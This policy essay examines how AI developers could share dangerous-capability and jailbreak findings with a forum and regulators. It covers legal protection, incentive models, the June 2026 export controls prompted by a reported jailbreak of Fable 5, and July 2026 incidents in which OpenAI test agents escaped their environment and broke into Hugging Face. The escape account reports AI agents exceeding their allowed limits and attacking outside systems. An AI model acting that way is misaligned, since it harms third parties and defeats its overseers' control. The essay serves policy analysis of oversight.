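Giving the finding the same protection as a cyber threat indicator would remove much of this worry, but it could also let companies prevent damaging facts from being used against them. Suppose a developer learns that its filters fail against a simple attack, reports this to the forum, and releases the model anyway. If everything in the report became secret and unusable, the developer could argue in court that the plaintiffs could not use their best evidence. Companies would then have a reason to share their most embarrassing documents first.

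Hospitals have a similar arrangement under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets them send confidential reports of medical errors to specialist organisations that look for patterns. The Act protects those reports in court, but not the patient's original medical records. A Florida hospital nevertheless argued that it also covered incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2017, but an injured patient's family had to take the case that far to get the documents.

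Regulators could also be worse off if they are barred from acting on what they learn in a forum, because they could know that a model is dangerous and be unable to stop its release. Outside critics would have even less information than they do now.

### How to draft a narrower shield

The 2015 Act already contains some answers to these objections. As codified, it preserves other legal duties to give information to the government, protections for whistleblowers, otherwise lawful disclosures, and disclosures that a criminal case requires. Congress could copy these clauses into a law on AI capability findings. S. 5105, the antitrust bill, has its own disclosure exemption, but exempting information from disclosure does not determine how regulators and courts may use it.

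A narrower shield would protect the message but not the underlying facts. For the capability finding, the email to CAISI and the discussion that followed would be exempt from public-records requests, and neither plaintiffs nor regulators could use them as evidence. The original trial data, the chat logs and the record of why the company released the model would remain available through the usual legal procedures, even if the company had sent CAISI a copy of the trial data.

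A ban like the FAA's on using information derived from a report could block an entire investigation, because an AI company would argue that officials knew where to look only from what it had told them. Regulators should be free to use any evidence they can get through their own powers. They should also be able to use the report itself to stop a specific threat to life, as the 2015 Act allows for indicators.

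Sharing information in a forum should not reduce a company's legal duties to report it. A company that must describe its biology tests to EU officials, or report an incident to California, would still have to do so after sharing the same facts in the forum. Otherwise companies could use voluntary sharing to avoid mandatory reporting.

The 2015 Act gives officials no authority to make a federal contract depend on sharing indicators, and it would be a mistake to copy that limit for AI risk information. The limit may be reasonable for hackers' network addresses, but if the information is evidence that a model helps with a pandemic pathogen, a contract condition may be the government's best way to obtain it short of a reporting law.

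An expiry date would force Congress to check whether companies were sharing more and whether any had abused the protection. Ten years is too long for a first attempt in a field that changes this quickly, while the 2015 Act's recent extensions have been too short for companies to plan around. Four or five years would be a reasonable start, and anything shared before then would stay protected. Each report's secrecy could end separately, once experts judged that the report was no longer hazardous.

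## Why participants hold back, and who watches the forum

Legal protection can reduce what a company loses by sharing a finding, but it doesn't give the company a reason to share, because most of the benefit goes to whoever receives the finding. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this problem. Two companies have one finding each. A company gains 5 if it receives the other's finding and loses 2 if it discloses its own. The loss covers staff time, lost secrecy and the help given to a competitor. Neither company knows what the other will do.

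| | Second company shares | Second company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| First company shares | 3 for each | −2 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First company withholds | 5 for the first, −2 for the second | 0 for each |

If the second company shares, the first gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If the second withholds, the first loses 2 by sharing and nothing by withholding. Withholding is better by 2 in both cases. The second company faces the same choice, so both withhold and get nothing, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shared.

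### Excluding companies that don't contribute

A forum can change this by passing findings only to companies that have contributed one, as Kolt and colleagues proposed. A company that withholds while the other shares then gets 0 instead of 5, so a company that expects the other to share will share too and get 3. It may still hesitate to go first, so the forum could keep each finding sealed until both have arrived, and return it unopened if the other company sends nothing.

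A forum can't always tell when a company is withholding findings, because it doesn't know what the company has found. Suppose it catches and excludes a withholder with probability *d*. Withholding is then worth 5 × (1 − *d*) on average, and sharing is worth 3. For sharing to be the better choice, the forum has to catch more than 40 per cent of withholders.

Disclosing may also expose a company to a penalty, such as an order to withdraw its model. Let *F* be the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. Sharing is now worth 3 − *F*, so a company shares only if

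*d* > (2 + *F*) / 5.

If *F* is 1, the forum has to catch more than 60 per cent of withholders. If *F* is above 3, exclusion fails even if the forum catches every withholder, because a company that shares gets less than the 0 it would get by staying away. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 40 makes *F* equal to 4, so a company that shares loses 1 even when the other company shares too.

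Exclusion has other weaknesses. A company could earn its place by sharing a jailbreak, at almost no disadvantage to itself, and still withhold the capability finding. Exclusion can also hurt the public, because if a forum refuses to tell a developer that shares nothing about the jailbreak, an attacker can use that developer's model to harm other people. It would be better to exclude withholders from meetings, pooled results and test methods, but still send them urgent warnings.

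### What economists found about security sharing

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion for a different reason. In its model, disclosure has no direct cost, but a company still loses by sharing because its partner then spends less on security and has less to share in return.

Suppose two companies would each spend $10 million on security if they worked alone, and each agrees to share half of what its spending produces. In the simplest version of the model, each then spends $6.67 million and is exactly as safe as before. If one company stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending $10 million. Half of that still benefits the company that stopped sharing, so it needs to spend only $5 million. It saves $1.67 million and costs its partner $3.33 million. Gordon and colleagues concluded that sharing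 lowers everyone's total costs, but that companies free to choose will share nothing.

The model may understate the problem for AI, since it assumes that a company gains nothing when a rival suffers a breach. An AI developer could easily win customers because of a rival's scandal.

Gordon and colleagues suggested that the sharing centre charge each member for the losses other members suffer and pay it a fixed subsidy, so that a member that withheld information would pay for the resulting harm. This could conceivably work for stolen customer records. It would not work for pandemics, because nobody can measure the loss from one that didn't happen and no company could pay for one that did. Their call for more formal auditing of what members report is more useful. They also cited a 2002 survey in which about 48 per cent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident,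 and fewer than 10 per cent said it told an ISAC. The ISACs were only a few years old then, so the figure is weak evidence of how they perform today.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) is more hopeful because its model includes customers. If customers have more trust in companies that cooperate on security, sharing increases demand, and one company's sharing leads the other to share more. Large companies gain more from sharing than small ones, and companies in highly competitive industries have more reason to share. When one company commits first, both share more than if they had decided at the same time.

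These results hold only if sharing makes customers more confident. If it puts them off, the companies in the model share nothing. The hopeful results therefore fit the shared jailbreak better than the capability finding. A bank may well prefer an AI supplier that hears about jailbreaks early, but few customers would be reassured to learn that their supplier had warned officials about pathogen work.

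Part of the companies' gain in this model comes from weaker price competition, so their enthusiasm for a forum doesn't prove that the public benefits. Gal-Or and Ghose still found that sharing made society better off, provided members didn't use their meetings to fix prices. They also described how the security company NGSS cut its ties with CERT, the centre that coordinated software repairs, in January 2003 because it believed CERT had leaked NGSS's findings to potential competitors.

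### The June 2026 export controls

AI companies have a recent example of what *F* could look like. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign citizen, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

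The order followed a red-teaming result. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models. The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw them over what he called a "narrow potential jailbreak".

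Test results shared by Amazon, not Anthropic, therefore very probably prompted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. The details of the calls come from unnamed sources. A person quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns.

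It is less clear how much the jailbreak mattered compared with other grievances. Nolan reported that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, and that security agencies were uneasy about how many companies had access to Mythos. The government's letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter.

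The jailbreak was much less alarming than the response to it suggested. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

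A working forum would probably have made that comparison before anyone called the Treasury. Its staff would have needed Amazon's report, a few rival models and perhaps a day or two. Instead, a chief executive told officials about the jailbreak by phone, and they acted the next day.

The government first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, a standard that security experts thought might be impossible to meet. On 26 June it let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments.

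By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication and take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Fortune (2026) interpreted these promises as an attempt to prevent another delayed release.

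### What the controls did to the incentive to share

Anthropic now shares more with the government than before, which could be read as proof that pressure works. But it promised to inform officials while two of its products were under threat, and it made no equivalent commitment to inform competitors. Other developers will have noticed how little it took to trigger the controls.

Amazon faced no penalty for disclosing the jailbreak, so it can report the next one without worry. Developers, however, have a new reason to keep competitors' testers away from their models. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and had little to gain from a shutdown, but a company without such a stake could use a mediocre jailbreak to take a rival's product off the market for three weeks.

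Lawyers would also struggle to estimate *F*, because no published rule describes the penalty and officials could base it on a new legal theory. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

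CAISI's position within the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls, makes this worse. CAISI is the most suitable American recipient for the capability finding, but a company that reports a worrying trial to it is also telling the department that could stop foreigners from using the model. CAISI's involvement also helped Anthropic, however, because officials who can judge a finding for themselves are less likely to overreact to it. CAISI's director joined the negotiations, and its researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

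Nobody should promise companies that officials will never act on what they hear. Aviation regulators can waive a pilot's penalty at little cost, but a dangerous model would still be on sale after a similar waiver. The government could instead publish the steps it will follow:

1. CAISI checks the finding and tests whether other available models can do the same thing.
2. The developer gets the evidence and, say, 48 hours to reply.
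3. Officials decide, and give the developer their reasons in writing.

Officials could skip ahead if an attack were under way. These steps would lower *F* mainly by catching false alarms, so they would do little for a company whose model really was dangerous. That company would need a reason to fear hiding the danger more than disclosing it.

The government is also a customer. In June President Trump signed a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI that tells agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. Lau and colleagues reported that many people thought it was aimed at Anthropic, although the NSA reportedly kept its access to Mythos under a waiver. The NSA's director also decides which models cross the government's threshold for cyber capabilities. When a company warns the NSA that its model is very good at breaking into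 computers, the warning is also a sales pitch. The company might exaggerate what the model can do in order to win a contract, and officials might go easy on a supplier they depend on. Keeping the warnings from purchasing staff would help, but not if the same senior official is responsible for both buying models and deciding which ones cross the threshold.

### How news travelled in two incidents

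In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them an internal prototype, escaped from their test environment during an OpenAI evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery of it come from OpenAI's August technical report, and the other July dates come from Lau and colleagues.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew the source |
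|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | Still nobody, as far as is known |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly, and adds that it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test | Everyone |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | Everyone |
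| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish fuller investigations | Everyone |

From 16 to 20 July, Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had the records that would identify it. A forum might have saved some of those four days by letting Hugging Face send technical signs of the attack to every large developer and ask whether they matched any of their tests. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to realise that its own agents were involved, and it couldn't have told a forum before then.

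The details also became public in stages. Reuters later reported that the agents had compromised a client of another technology company, Modal. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. If Anthropic had noticed the first break-in at the time and warned other developers, OpenAI would have had good reason to check its own test environment before July. Two companies having much the same problem months apart is close to the kind of evidence needed to make the case for a forum, though it concerns the safety of tests rather than a model's abilities in biology.

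In the second incident, a foreign government needed the information. OpenAI learned in August that a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed. It told Australia on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on the day in August it found out. Under a 72-hour rule like the one in New York's RAISE Act, Australia would have heard by 3 September at the latest.

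Some of the delay may have been justified, for example by the need to work out what had happened. But even an early warning that something might be wrong would have let Australian officials start their own checks. Other governments with similar portals would have wanted the same warning. A company that deals with governments one at a time has to decide which ones to warn, and it may not know which of them run vulnerable systems.

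Neither incident tested whether a company would volunteer a dangerous finding that nobody else could discover. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI came forward, so staying silent would have been risky for OpenAI. A capability finding leaves no victim who could report it.

### Findings that a company leaves out

A company can mislead a forum without saying anything false. It might run trials on three steps of pathogen work and share only the results from the two in which volunteers did badly. It might share results from an early version of the model, or report an average score that hides an alarming result on one task. Other members would see it contributing regularly, and a rule excluding non-contributors would not affect it.

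An auditor can catch some of this by comparing what the company shared with its internal records. Suppose a company has run 40 biology tests and left four out of its reports. An auditor who picks ten of the 40 at random has a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one of the missing four. Picking five gives a 43 per cent chance, just above the 40 per cent needed in the sharing game when *F* is zero.

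This works only if the list of 40 is complete, so the auditor should build it from records that are hard to falsify afterwards, such as computing logs, payments to laboratories and contracts with outside testers. An uplift trial with human volunteers leaves plenty of these records, but a few engineers questioning a model for an afternoon may leave only chat logs, which the company controls.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In the sharing game without exclusion, sharing is the better choice only if the expected fine for withholding exceeds 2 + *F*. A year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, less than 0.04 per cent of Anthropic's recent $965 billion valuation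 by investors. Such a fine might not outweigh the fear of losing a flagship model for weeks.

Embedded evaluators, like the METR team that began working inside Anthropic in October, can ask about tests while they are happening, so they are more likely than visiting auditors to hear about a test that someone would rather not mention. But they usually owe the company confidentiality, so they may know that a report to the forum is incomplete but be unable to say so. Their contracts should let them tell the forum, without the company's permission, that a report leaves out something important, but not what it is. The forum could then ask the company for the missing information, and the evaluators would not have disclosed any hazardous details.

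Employees are the best check on unlogged tests. Hiding a test gets harder as more people know about it, for the same reason that leaks are more likely in a large group. If 20 people know about a hidden test and each has an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 46 per cent. The real figure could be much lower, because people who share a manager and hold stock in the same company don't act independently.

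The chance also depends on a safe place to report. An engineer who thinks her company has hidden the capability finding shouldn't have to choose between staying silent and going to a journalist, who may have no secure way to store a transcript about pathogens. She needs a named official or independent body with biologists, secure storage and a duty to reply, and the law has to protect her even if she is honestly mistaken. The House's defence bill would create an AI incident reporting programme with whistleblower protections, but only for the Defense Department. California's protections for employees of large developers are more relevant, although a state office may not have anyone who can judge a virology trial.

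Unwillingness to speak is probably not the main obstacle. In July, more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter about preparing for a possible slowdown in AI. But signing a letter with so many others is much safer than reporting your own employer.

### Rules written out of sight

Even a forum whose members shared everything honestly would worry people outside it. Its members would be among the most powerful companies in the world, meeting officials in private to discuss which AI abilities are too dangerous. Their shared opinion could easily become the government's rule. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter essay, argues that a company helping to set a safety threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor's model clears it. Some of the essay's factual claims are unsourced, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

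The scale for rating jailbreaks is a good example. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the June controls, partly because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily someone can use it and find it. Amazon's jailbreak added almost nothing to existing tools, so it would score very low on the first measure. That is a sensible way to judge it, but a company that the government had just punished helped write the standard, and that company would probably have escaped punishment under it.

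The government has been secretive too. By the end of July, the White House had shown its draft safety standards to the leading developers for comment but had not published them, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan complained that appointees were deciding who could use the newest models with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's own AI Action Plan, said its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral, but Trahan, a Democrat who wants stricter regulation, made much the same complaint.

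The most effective answer is to separate findings from rules. A jailbreak or a virology result may need to stay secret, but a proposed threshold, a rating scale or a testing standard usually doesn't. Forum members who want to recommend a rule should publish the text and take comments from outsiders, as NIST is doing with its guidance on uplift. A startup could then object to a threshold without seeing the secret findings behind it, though it might still be unable to show that the threshold is wrong.

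Some ordinary safeguards would let outsiders watch the rest of the forum's work:

| Safeguard | What it would involve | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Published membership | The names of member organisations and senior officials, who pays for the forum, and who drafts its recommendations | Private contacts between the same people outside the forum |
| Aggregate statistics | Yearly counts of each kind of finding, the time taken to share and repair, and how often officials acted on one | Silence about findings that nobody shared |
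| Legislative briefings | Closed sessions twice a year for a few legislators from both parties and staff with clearances | Legislators can't tell voters what they heard, and may lack the expertise to challenge it |
| Delayed release | A publication date for every finding, which outside reviewers can postpone if they give written reasons | The public learns too late to influence the decision, and some biology may never be safe to publish |

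In a small forum, readers of the published statistics could often guess which company a single capability finding came from. The forum could therefore publish small numbers in bands, such as "one to three", but it should always report a zero. A year with no capability findings would suggest either that the models were harmless or that members were holding back, and legislators could ask which was true.

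Briefings would have been useful in June, when four members of the House had to write to Lutnick to ask what legal authority he had used. Legislators should also hear separately from an embedded evaluator or an auditor, because otherwise they will know only what the forum's staff choose to tell them.

Delayed release suits jailbreaks better than biology findings, which reviewers might keep postponing for decades. The forum should at least publish how many findings reviewers have postponed and for how long, so that people can see whether secrecy has become routine.

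None of these safeguards would have revealed the conversation that mattered most in 2026. Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call about another subject, then spoke directly to a cabinet member. Publishing a forum's membership and minutes does not prevent the chief executive of a very large company from calling the Treasury Secretary privately.
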